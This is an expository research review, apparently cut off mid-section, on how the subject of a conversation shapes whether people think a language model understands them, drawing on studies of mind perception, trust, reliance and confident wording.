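# How the subject of a conversation changes whether people think a language model understands

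## What people mean when they say a machine understands

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the words so far. Developers first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict hidden words in web pages, books and other writing. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT and similar chatbots work this way. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe the network as a complex statistical model of how words and phrases correlate, and add that even the researchers who build such systems have limited intuitions about them.

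Users see fluent replies, which are well formed, apt and easy to read whether or not they are correct. Among people, fluent speech is fair evidence of a mind. When somebody says that it is raining, listeners assume that the speaker knows about weather and has felt rain, as the philosopher Cheryl Chen points out in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). Users make similar assumptions about machines. In the 1960s, users credited ELIZA, a very simple chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, with understanding them, and researchers still call this tendency the Eliza effect.

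An attribution of understanding is a person's judgement, expressed in words or behaviour, that a system understands something, whether or not it does. This judgement can depend on the subject of the conversation. Someone may attribute understanding to a model when it writes a proof but not when it offers comfort.

### Three subject domains and two kinds of understanding

The subject domain of a conversation is what it is about. The technical domain covers subjects that require specialist knowledge and usually have checkable answers, such as mathematics, law or medicine. For example, a student asks why the product of two odd numbers is always odd. The model answers by writing the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and multiplying them to get 2(2ab + a + b) + 1, which is odd because it is one more than an even number. Anyone who knows school algebra can check each line.

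The emotional domain is conversation about the user's own feelings, relationships or personal troubles. For example, a woman writes that she has stopped answering her friends since her father died. The model replies that messages can feel like one more demand during grief, and asks which friend would be easiest to write to. There is no answer key to check the reply against, and she is the best judge of whether it fits.

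The everyday domain covers small talk, common sense and ordinary practical matters, and requires no specialist knowledge. For example, someone asks how to stop a sandwich going soggy before lunch, and the model suggests packing the tomato separately.

Subjects overlap (a question about child custody after a divorce is both legal and emotional), and the conversations differ in more than their subject. The reply about grief is warm and ends in a question, while the algebra reply is impersonal. The woman and the student need different things, and both probably arrive with opinions about what computers are good at. If people credit the model with more understanding in one of these conversations, a researcher cannot tell which difference was responsible without holding the others fixed, which few studies do.

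The thing a model might understand also varies. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and note that understanding a programming language may involve a different notion from understanding a person. Subject understanding means grasping a topic, such as why a proof works, while personal understanding means grasping a particular person's goals, situation or feelings.

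Suppose a student writes that he has failed statistics twice, will lose his scholarship if he fails again, and still doesn't understand what a p-value is. The model could answer that a p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, assuming there is no real effect, and warn him that it is not the probability that there is no effect. This reply is correct and addresses a common mistake, but anyone who asked would get the same one. It shows subject understanding without personal understanding. Or the model could say that worrying about his scholarship must make every definition feel threatening, suggest starting with the exam question he got wrong last time, and then tell him that a p-value is the probability that there is no effect. This reply suits his situation, but its definition of a p-value is wrong.

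Personal understanding may also require more of whoever does the understanding. Chen and colleagues mention the view that truly understanding a grieving person requires some experience of what grief is like. They also imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex. Another patient, Alex B., is so similar that talking with her would have left the system in the same internal state, but the system has never met her. Anyone inclined to say that it understands Alex but not Alex B. is treating its history with a person as part of understanding them. Few people would require such a history for understanding a proof. Psychologists make a related distinction when they measure mind perception, the judgement that something has mental states. They usually ask about intelligence (the capacity to reason, remember, plan and know) and experience (the capacity to feel things such as joy, fear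 or pain).

### How understanding differs from knowledge

In ordinary talk, "she knows why" and "she understands why" often mean the same thing. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard described a case in which only the first applies. A house burns down because of faulty wiring, and the father tells his young son so. The boy can give his teacher the reason, and the teacher would say that he knows why his house burned down. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard denies that he understands why.

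In *Depth and deference*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015) tested whether people without philosophical training draw the same line. In four online experiments, they asked adults in the United States about human characters. Their main variable was explanatory depth, roughly how far a person could keep answering if someone kept asking how and why.

In the first experiment, participants read about Richard, who can recite facts about Mercury and the theory of general relativity. In one version, he has never heard that relativity explains certain oddities in Mercury's orbit. In the other, he has learned that it does but could not answer any follow-up questions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that Richard "knows why" the orbit has these oddities, or that he "understands why". When he had never heard of the explanation, both ratings were low and about equal. When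 he had learned only that relativity explains the oddities, both ratings were higher, but agreement was significantly higher for "knows" than for "understands".

The second experiment followed one student, Edward, through four stages of learning about the extinction of the dinosaurs. On Monday he does not know that an asteroid was involved. On Tuesday he learns only that an impact caused the extinction. Later he learns the basic mechanism, that debris blocked the sunlight and plants stopped growing normally, but he cannot explain why other impacts did no such damage. By the last stage he can explain that too. Ratings of Edward's knowledge and understanding both rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top, and his knowledge was rated higher than his understanding at every stage after Monday.

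Wilkenfeld and colleagues proposed that people use the stricter word, "understand," to mark someone as an expert to consult. In the third experiment, 65 participants read eight stories in which a person accidentally presses some keys and an "X" appears on a computer screen. The characters ranged from someone who knew almost nothing about computers to someone who knew more about the relevant hardware and software than anyone else. Participants rated each character's knowledge and understanding of why the "X" appeared, and then said whether the character would be a good person to consult about how to make an "X" appear, a technical problem with a computer, and a difficult problem in economics.

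The researchers then calculated how closely each participant's answers correlated across the eight stories. For producing an "X", knowledge and understanding ratings predicted willingness to consult equally well, with average correlations of about 0.86. For the general computer problem, understanding was the better predictor, at 0.74 against 0.68 for knowledge. A fourth experiment with 47 participants asked separately whether the character could solve a computer problem and whether the character could advise someone else on it. Understanding again predicted the answers better than knowledge, at 0.72 against 0.62, and this held as much for solving as for advising.

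Just over half of the participants (34 of 65) gave the same economics answer for all eight characters, most often the midpoint of the scale, so they gave no credit there for expertise with computers. The other 31 tended to trust the computer experts more on economics, with an average correlation of 0.53. People therefore seem to treat understanding as holding across a field, but disagree about whether it extends beyond that field. For a language model, a human generalization function describes this kind of inference. It represents how a person's belief about the model's answer to one question changes after seeing its answer to another.

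Wilkenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their correlational results do not show that the purpose of attributing understanding is to pick out experts. They also excluded many people who did not finish or who failed a reading check, and in two of the experiments they excluded more people than they kept. The most important limitation here is that the stories told readers outright what each character could and could not explain. A chatbot user has to guess the depth of its understanding from its replies, and can easily mistake fluency for depth.

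Luck, as well as depth, may separate understanding from knowledge. Some philosophers have argued that a person can understand something through a lucky accident, such as picking up the one accurate history book on a shelf of bad ones, but cannot know it that way. In a follow-up study, *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo found that such luck only weakly affected people's judgements. They found no evidence that people were more willing to attribute understanding than knowledge in these cases.

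### Whether the machine really understands

How people use the word "understand" does not settle whether a language model understands anything. The best-known argument for separating these questions is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. In Searle's summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions to pass out correct answers, and the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he does not understand a word. Searle concluded that no computer understands a language merely by running a program, however good its answers. Experts have never agreed on this. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether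 a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who responded, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

Opinion may have shifted since. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers from several fields, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Only about a third of them listed understanding among the things that current systems lack. The comparison is loose, because the earlier survey asked what is possible in principle, while this one asked respondents to tick deficiencies, and those who left understanding unticked did not necessarily think that the systems understand. Only 29% of respondents called the systems intelligent. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues still call the field "deeply divided"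 in their 2026 textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*.

The arguments for and against machine understanding are stronger for some subjects than for others. Sceptics hold that a model learns the form of language from text but not its meaning, since words must at some point connect to something outside language. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle: a model can use the word but has never had the sensation. One reply, set out by van Duijn and colleagues, is that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and text contains many of these relations. Their examples include "prime number" and "quark", which people don't learn by touch either. An expert could therefore consistently hold that a model has some understanding of number theory but none of grief, and ordinary users who make the same distinction are not necessarily confused.

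People also disagree about what counts as understanding. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates it from a Newtonian formula that ignores air resistance and gets 76%. People who equate understanding with good performance will favour the table, while those who think performance is only evidence of understanding, which depends on a program's internal structure, will favour the formula. Chatbot users cannot see that structure, so they judge by the replies.

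Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that practitioners have to judge whether a model understands before philosophers settle the question. A doctor who gets an unexpected diagnosis from a model has to decide whether it has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are connected, or is only parroting medical language. If a human colleague explained the diagnosis well, she could infer general competence, because in people these abilities usually come together. Queloz and Beckmann think this inference is risky with language models, whose answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. If they are right, the habit Wilkenfeld and colleagues documented, of treating someone who understands something as an expert across the field, is a good one that can mislead people when they apply it to machines.

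### Belief, pretence and figures of speech

People can say "It understands me" without believing it. A man may say it of a chatbot after a bad week and mean it literally. He may say it while playing along with a fictional companion, as he might talk about a cartoon character's feelings. Or he may mean only that the program responds well to what he types, as drivers say that a car does not like the cold.

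*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) distinguishes ten attitudes a person might have when saying that a chatbot is conscious. Peters thinks much of the analysis also applies to other humanlike descriptions. In three of the ten, the speaker need not treat the claim as true, even privately. Strategic pretence is making the claim for gain, as when a company advertises a companion chatbot as an "empathetic friend" but states on a help page that it is not sentient. Conformist affirmation is giving the answer that seems expected, and allegiance affirmation is making the claim to show loyalty to a group, such as an online fan forum.

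Other speakers fall short of full belief. In imaginative affirmation, the user treats the claim as true within a game of make-believe. In acceptance, the user reasons from the claim and acts on it, perhaps out of caution, without judging it true. A person with an in-between belief sincerely says they believe the claim but in other ways reacts as if it were false. Some people do fully believe the claim. A newcomer might form an unbiased belief from humanlike replies and would revise it on learning more, while a person with a biased belief keeps it despite the evidence because of comfort or wishful thinking. Peters places two kinds of delusion, non-bizarre and bizarre, at the far end of the range. Both resist even overwhelming evidence and damage the person's life.

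An "agree" answer on a survey looks the same whether the respondent means literally or figuratively that a machine understands. Peters observes that studies of consciousness attribution have relied entirely on self-reports. The ambiguity is a bigger problem when researchers compare conversation topics. If users talk more figuratively about a chatbot that consoles them than about one that does their algebra, average ratings of understanding would differ between the two even if beliefs about the machine were identical. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by asking respondents whether they mean the statement literally, checking whether they draw conclusions from it, and seeing whether they still agree with it after hearing evidence against it.

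### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in a system, while reliance is acting on what the system says, as observed in choices or reported by the user. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) credits Lee and See with this distinction between an attitude and a behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that trust is a broad impression of a system, whereas reliance means accepting or rejecting its advice case by case. Reliance is calibrated when people rely on the system where it is right and not where it is wrong.

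Some philosophers use "trust" more strictly. In *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025), genuine trust implies crediting the other party with human qualities such as goodwill, while reliance needs only a sense of how likely the technology is to work. A user can think a chatbot is good at algebra without trusting it in this strict sense, but she may come to trust it that way if she feels that it understands her.

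A person who trusts a model more than someone else does can still rely on it less. Two tenants might ask a model how much notice they must give before moving out. One rates her trust in the model at six out of seven, but then calls a housing adviser and follows the adviser's answer. The other rates his trust at two, but copies the notice period from the model's reply because his letter has to go out that night. A researcher who had only the ratings would wrongly conclude that she relies on the model more than he does.

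## Attributing thought and attributing feeling

A tenant who trusts a model's answer about her notice period presumably believes that it knows things and can reason, but she need not believe that it feels anything. Psychologists have measured these two judgements separately since 2007, and their results suggest one way the subject of a conversation could affect trust. A question about tenancy law seems to require a system that can think, while a conversation about grief may seem to require one that can feel.

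### Two dimensions of mind perception

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, including a frog, a family dog, a baby, several adults, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one question, usually about one of 18 mental capacities. For example, respondents who chose the survey on pain saw all 78 possible pairs of characters and marked on a five-point scale which character in each pair was more capable of feeling pain. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys.

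The researchers then used factor analysis, a family of statistical methods for finding a few dimensions that underlie many related measurements. Each capacity had 13 average scores, one for each character, and the researchers calculated how closely each pair of capacities correlated across the characters. Fear and hunger correlated strongly because people tend to credit the same characters with both. A computer then found the weighted combination of capacities that accounted for the most variation in the scores, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounted for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

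Each of the 18 capacities contributes one unit of variation, for a total of 18. The leading combination of capacities accounted for 15.85 units, or 88%, and the next for 1.46, or 8%. The researchers kept only these two because no other combination accounted for more than a single capacity's one unit.

At this stage the leading combination mostly reflects how much mind of any kind a character seems to have. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers rotated the two dimensions, turning the axes until each capacity lined up as far as possible with one axis or the other. They called the rotated dimensions experience and agency. Each capacity's score is then roughly a weighted sum of a character's experience and its agency, and Gray and colleagues published the weights. Six of the 18 appear here:

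| Capacity | Weight on experience | Weight on agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |

The share of a capacity's variation that the two dimensions explain is the sum of its squared weights, which is about 96% for hunger. The same calculation across all 18 capacities shows that each rotated dimension explains a little under half of the total variation. The 88% figure therefore does not mean that people judge minds mainly by their feelings. Hunger and self-control each have nearly all their weight on one dimension, while consciousness has about equal weight on both.

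Agency and experience were also linked to different moral judgements. Respondents thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death, and found it more painful to imagine harming characters with more experience. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Studies of language models often measure something close to agency under the name of intelligence.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that this method shows how people compare characters, which may differ from how they think mental capacities fit together. Each survey in the 2007 study had covered only one capacity. Weisman and colleagues instead asked each participant to rate a single character on 40 capacities. In their first study, 200 people judged a beetle and 205 judged a robot. The researchers chose these characters because people disagree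 about what they can do. If the participants who thought the robot could remember things also tended to think it could make choices, the researchers inferred that people see those capacities as related.

The ratings fell into three groups, which Weisman and colleagues called body (such as hunger, pain and tiredness), heart (such as embarrassment, pride and guilt) and mind (such as remembering things, recognising someone and making choices). Three more studies produced the same groups, including one that covered 21 entities from a stapler to an adult human. But when they repeated the 2007 procedure, they found experience and agency again. Both schemes seem to describe something real, and which one appears depends on whether people are comparing characters or capacities.

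The most important disagreement for conversations with chatbots is about the capacity to understand how others are feeling, which both teams asked about and which is close to what this report calls personal understanding. In the 2007 results it belongs to agency, along with memory and planning, but in the 2017 results it belongs to the heart, along with guilt and pride. A user who says that a chatbot understands her grief may therefore be crediting it with a kind of thinking or with something closer to an emotional life.

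### Taking advice from ChatGPT

For *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US adults about ChatGPT. Participants rated whether it has conscious experiences on a scale from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100, and the mean rating was about 26. The University of Waterloo reported that two-thirds of them think such tools have some degree of consciousness, but that fraction includes everyone who gave a rating above 1. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings.

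A year later, the same two researchers and a philosopher tested whether attributions like these predict how people use a model's advice (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*). They analysed data from 410 US adults, who each answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia or Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format. It was right about 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' first answers.

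Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, each on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten states concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. About half gave these ratings before the country questions and half afterwards. The mean rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

The advice contradicted participants' first answers on 39% of questions, and they switched on 58% of those. They ended up no more accurate, since the advice was no better than their own guesses. Participants who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often. In the researchers' statistical model, an intelligence rating ten points higher went with roughly three percentage points more switching.

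Higher experience ratings went with slightly less switching. This result is less secure because it only just reached significance in a conventional test (p = 0.042), although a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival models explain the data, supported it more strongly. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI as volatile, biased or unpredictable, and so doubt it on factual questions. Participants came with their own beliefs about ChatGPT, so the study cannot show that those beliefs affected switching.

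Participants who thought ChatGPT more conscious said that they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they did not take more of it. The correlation between consciousness ratings and switching was −0.10, and the Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive relationship.

One likely reason is that "consciousness" combines thought and feeling. In this study, as in the 2007 weights, ratings of consciousness rose with ratings of both intelligence and experience. Higher intelligence ratings went with more switching and higher experience ratings with less, so the two could largely cancel out. The wording of the trust questions may matter too. Consciousness ratings correlated only weakly (0.11) with stated trust on the country questions themselves. Somebody asked about ChatGPT's advice "in general" might think of conversations in which a capacity to feel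 would be useful, but that capacity hardly helps in comparing Colombia with Germany.

Colombatto and colleagues also note that trust and reliance can diverge, and cite earlier research in which human-likeness affected stated trust more than behaviour. In their own study, participants who reported more trust on the country questions did switch more (a correlation of 0.58). But consciousness ratings had a correlation of only 0.25 with general trust, accounting for about 6% of its variation, so other factors could easily have driven both trust and switching.

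### The "specificity of mind"

Experiments in which the researchers supplied the beliefs give stronger evidence about cause and effect. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, had people play two economic games with robot partners. In the dictator game, a player receives money and decides how much to give to a partner who has no say. In the trust game, whatever the player sends triples in value, and the partner then decides how much to return. A player who sends $10 gets back $15 if the partner splits the resulting $30 evenly, but nothing if the partner is selfish. Giving in the dictator game therefore measures generosity, while sending money in the trust game depends on expecting the partner to reciprocate.

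In an experiment with 730 participants, the researchers varied a picture of the robot from very machine-like to very human-like. Participants gave more in the dictator game to robots whose pictures suggested more capacity to feel, and sent more in the trust game to those whose pictures suggested more agency. But the pictures might have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness. In a further experiment with 150 people, the researchers kept the picture constant and varied only whether they described the robot as able to feel pain, and whether they described it as able to plan actions and exercise self-control.

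Participants were more generous to robots that could supposedly feel pain, and more trusting of robots that could supposedly plan and control themselves. Each effect held whether or not the robot supposedly had the other ability. Oudah and colleagues call this the "specificity of mind", meaning that perceiving different dimensions of a mind leads to different kinds of social behaviour.

The result applies only partly to language models. Sending money to a robot is different from accepting its advice, and a partner's self-control matters more to whether it will play fair than to whether it knows the law. Like the readers of Wilkenfeld and colleagues' stories, these participants were told the robot's capacities and did not have to guess them.

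### Describing a model as a machine, a tool or a companion

Descriptions can also change what people attribute to language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or no video. The machine video explained how models generate text, the tool video described which tasks they suit, and the companion video presented them as possible social partners with intentions. All three videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and basic account of how models learn.

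All participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, using seven-point scales. Factor analysis sorted the capacities into cognitive, emotional and physiological groups, which resemble the mind, heart and body of the 2017 study. People who had watched the companion video gave mean ratings of 5.00 for cognitive capacities and 2.15 for emotional ones, compared with 4.47 and 1.62 among everyone else. Physiological ratings were near the bottom of the scale in every group. The companion effect remained when the researchers removed the five capacities that the video had mentioned. The machine and tool videos made no clear difference to the ratings.

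Both increases were 0.53 points, so a video about social partnership raised ratings of thinking as much as ratings of feeling. Although the companion group rated models higher on thinking, it reported the lowest trust in their outputs, at 4.31 out of 7. The tool group reported the highest, at 4.77. The effect on attributed capacities appeared again nine months later with 604 new participants and a shorter list of capacities, but the videos had little overall effect on how often people relied on a model's answers.

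Other researchers have found that human-like wording makes little difference. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described language models in human-like or computational terms, and found no effect on the mental capacities they attributed to the models. In a larger experiment, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. One version stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Across both technologies, the evidence favoured the conclusion that wording had no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes.

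The conflict is smaller than it first appears. Hou and colleagues asked about matters such as who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace doctors, not which capacities AI has. Their participants were also open to persuasion, since a separate group who read articles about catastrophic risks came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. Stone's result is harder to reconcile with the videos because it directly concerns the capacities people attribute to AI. The best explanation may be that what people are told about a language model matters more than the vocabulary used, since the companion video gave viewers a different account of what a language model is, while Hou and colleagues changed only the words.

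Advertising can make it hard to isolate the effect of a conversation's subject. Someone who talks to a chatbot about her feelings may be using a product advertised as a companion. If she attributes more feeling to it than a programmer attributes to a coding assistant, the cause could be the advertising rather than the subject of the conversation.

### An argument that the subject should matter

The research on mind perception suggests an argument for expecting the subject of a conversation to affect trust. It has three premises:

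- People attribute thought and feeling to a model separately.
- They treat fluency in a subject as evidence for the capacity that the subject seems to require. A clear proof suggests that the model can think, and an apt reply about grief suggests that it can feel, or at least that it grasps feelings.
- They trust a model in a subject to the extent that they credit it with the matching capacity.

If all of this is true, a user could come to trust a model's algebra without becoming more willing to take its advice about her marriage. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of the argument than for others.

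People in several surveys credited language models with far more thought than feeling. The ratings in the country study were 59 for thought and 12 for feeling. Stone found that people rated ChatGPT below adults but above infants, animals and robots for thinking, and below all of these except robots for experience. These views are consistent, since *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that crediting a system with competence does not automatically imply that it has subjective experience.

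However, separate attributions can influence each other, as the companion video's equal effect on thinking and feeling shows. They also depend on what else a questionnaire asks. *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* reports four studies in which 719 people in the UK read about humans and machines that were more or less sensitive to their surroundings. Greater sensitivity raised ratings of awareness for both. But when participants also rated consciousness, they judged the most sensitive machines to be less aware than equally sensitive humans. Asking about happiness and reasoning in the same survey might similarly widen the gap between their ratings. The surveys support the premise, but they are weaker evidence for the exact size of the gap.

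People infer minds from conversation. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which babies of about a year old watched an adult talk to a furry box that beeped back. When the box then turned, the babies followed its "gaze" as they would a person's. This shows only that conversation suggests some kind of mind, whereas the argument depends on people inferring thinking from fluency in technical subjects and feeling from fluency in emotional ones.

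The evidence on attributing thought is mixed. In the follow-up to the video experiment, Chen, Kim and colleagues had some participants answer factual questions using a model's replies, many of them wrong or self-contradictory, before rating what models can do. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who had used the replies gave lower cognitive ratings. In the companion group, for example, their mean rating was 5.41, against 5.83 for people who had not yet seen the replies. Emotional ratings showed no such change, as the argument predicts. Across all groups combined, however, the researchers found no reliable change in cognitive ratings.

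The country study offers even less support. Participants who received more accurate advice did not rate ChatGPT as more intelligent, even when they gave their ratings afterwards. But this is a weak test, because participants did not learn from the task which country had the larger population. People can respond to a model's accuracy only if they can detect it, and fluency is usually easier to detect.

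For feeling, the closest evidence comes from *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), which compared conversation topics. Subjective, personally relevant topics such as relationship advice led people to see the model as more human-like and to feel more connected to it than objective topics did. But seeing a model as more human-like doesn't necessarily mean crediting it with feelings, since it could also include crediting it with better reasoning. The feeling of connection is the user's own, so it doesn't show that the user attributes feelings to the model.

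Style may also explain part of the difference. *AI models as consciousness attributors* summarises an earlier survey in which a model's reflections on its own thinking and its expressions of emotion affected perceived consciousness more than its apparent knowledge did. The same cue raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) describes similar effects from emotional tone, references to a personal past and phrases such as "I might be wrong". A model can use that phrase as easily in a proof as in a conversation about divorce, but emotional subjects probably invite more of these cues overall.

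The argument assumes that people trust a language model on a subject to the extent that they attribute to it the capacity the subject calls for. The evidence supports this for factual questions. In the country study, the more intelligence people attributed to the model, the more they took its advice, and the money games show that beliefs about different capacities can have different effects. But the argument also requires that the capacity that predicts trust change with the subject. Colombatto and colleagues used only one task, a factual one, and they acknowledge that the capacity for emotion may matter more than intelligence for advice about relationships or mental health.

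Later work suggests that warmth does not simply replace competence. In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su (2026) compared high-risk and low-risk requests for advice. In every context, trust based on competence, reliability and professionalism most strongly predicted whether people followed the advice. Supportive language increased emotional trust, which predicted adherence only when the risk was low.

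A personal subject can be risky, such as whether to leave a marriage, or fairly safe, such as what to write in a friend's birthday message. If Su's result extends to personal subjects, a user might follow a warm model's suggestion for the message but still want evidence of competence before following its advice about the marriage. Emotional trust is also a feeling towards the adviser, and a user could have it without believing that the model feels anything.

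Whether people trust a model's personal or moral advice may depend on whether it seems to share their values, which is separate from how much thought or feeling they attribute to it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that shared values can build trust between people, and that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. Suppose a model advises a nurse to report a colleague's mistake because hospital rules require it, but she cares more about whether a patient was harmed. She could reject the advice because she disagrees with the model's priorities, even if she thinks it is intelligent and compassionate.

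A direct test of the argument would ask the same people factual and personal questions, keep the style of the advice constant, and measure separately how much intelligence and how much experience they attribute to the model. If the argument is right, people who attribute more experience to the model should take more of its advice on the personal questions, the opposite of the slight negative relationship in the country study. Since personal dilemmas rarely have a known correct answer, the experiment could show whether people followed the advice, but usually not whether they were right to.

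## Mathematics, law and other technical subjects

A student who watches a model write out a proof may conclude that it understands mathematics. The proof may have persuaded her, or she may have already believed that computers are good at mathematics. Researchers can separate these explanations by hiding the model's answers, so that people can judge only by the subject, or by keeping the subject constant and varying how technical the wording is.

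### Relying on answers that nobody can see

For *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people in the United States to play a trivia game with five AI agents. Each agent handled one subject: college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion or law. The questions came from a large collection that researchers use to test language models. In each round, a participant saw a question and the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. The participant then chose whether to use the agent's answer or look the question up later.

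Participants earned points for relying on an agent's correct answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for choosing to look the answer up. The points did not affect their pay.

The opening words were phrases that nine language models had often produced. Zhou and colleagues sorted them into confident phrases ("Undoubtedly it's..."), moderately confident ones ("I believe it's...") and uncertain ones ("It could be..."), and used the same kinds of phrase in every subject. The table gives the percentage of the time that participants relied on the agent:

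| Wording | College mathematics | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90.1 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| Moderately confident | 58.5 | 59.8 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Uncertain | 14.6 | 12.0 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

With moderately confident wording, participants relied on the agent 59.8% of the time in algebra and 49.6% in law. With uncertain wording, they relied on it twice as often in college mathematics as in law. Wording made a much bigger difference than subject. In every subject, reliance fell by 27 to 36 percentage points when the wording changed from confident to moderately confident. With confident wording, participants relied on the agent slightly more in philosophy than in algebra.

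These participants never saw a proof whose fluency could have impressed them, so the gap between subjects must come from what they already believed about machines, the subjects or the questions. A belief that machines are good at mathematics may not explain all of it. One of the religion questions asked what "ajiva" means in Jain traditions, which anyone can quickly look up. One of the mathematics questions asked whether a polynomial satisfies Eisenstein's criterion, a test that can show that a polynomial does not factor. Someone who has never studied algebra would hardly know where to start looking. Some participants may have relied on the agent in mathematics because answering without it seemed hopeless.

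The paper contains two different lists of subjects. The one in its overview of the experiments (accounting, psychology, law, clinical knowledge and trivia) belongs to a pilot study, whose results are in an appendix. With moderately confident wording, pilot participants relied on the agent 58.0% of the time in accounting, 56.2% in clinical knowledge, 55.6% in psychology, and 51.8% in both trivia and law. Law, which tied for last here, was also lowest in the main experiment. Zhou and colleagues point out that accounting and some of the clinical questions, such as those on drug doses, involve calculation. Psychology usually doesn't, yet reliance was almost as high there, and with confident wording it was the highest of any subject, at 89.1%. People may be particularly wary of relying on a machine for law, as well as keen to rely on one for calculation.

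Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of AI agents as machines that are good at calculation. They found this ironic, because the chat models of the time produced likely text rather than calculating as a pocket calculator does. They ran their experiments between January and June 2024, with phrases from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Language models have become far better at mathematics since then, and people have had more practice using them, so the percentages are best read as a record of what a small group of Americans expected in 2024. In the version published in 2025, which covers nine studies and 450 participants, Zhou and colleagues still put the difference for questions involving calculation at 10%.

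Later studies that reuse the game do not show whether the gap persists. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied more on confident wording in all the languages tested, but used only geography questions. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) varied the subject, but used language models to simulate the users. With confident wording, the human participants had relied on the agent 6.8 percentage points more in mathematics than in law. Among five simulated users, the gap ranged from 9.0 to 68.5 points. With moderately confident wording, one of them relied on the agent slightly more in law than in algebra.

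Simulated users may exaggerate the differences people see between subjects. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), which compared models with people in two studies of scientific and religious testimony, found that models sorted speakers and vocabularies into tidier categories than people did. A simulated replication is therefore weak evidence of whether people in 2026 still trust a machine more with algebra than with law.

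### Objective and subjective tasks

The belief that machines suit some tasks better than others is older than chatbots. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports a series of experiments on when consumers avoid algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers follow. One experiment asked people how much they trusted either a human expert or an algorithm with 26 tasks. The tasks ranged from estimating air traffic to recommending music, according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), which later put the same tasks to language models.

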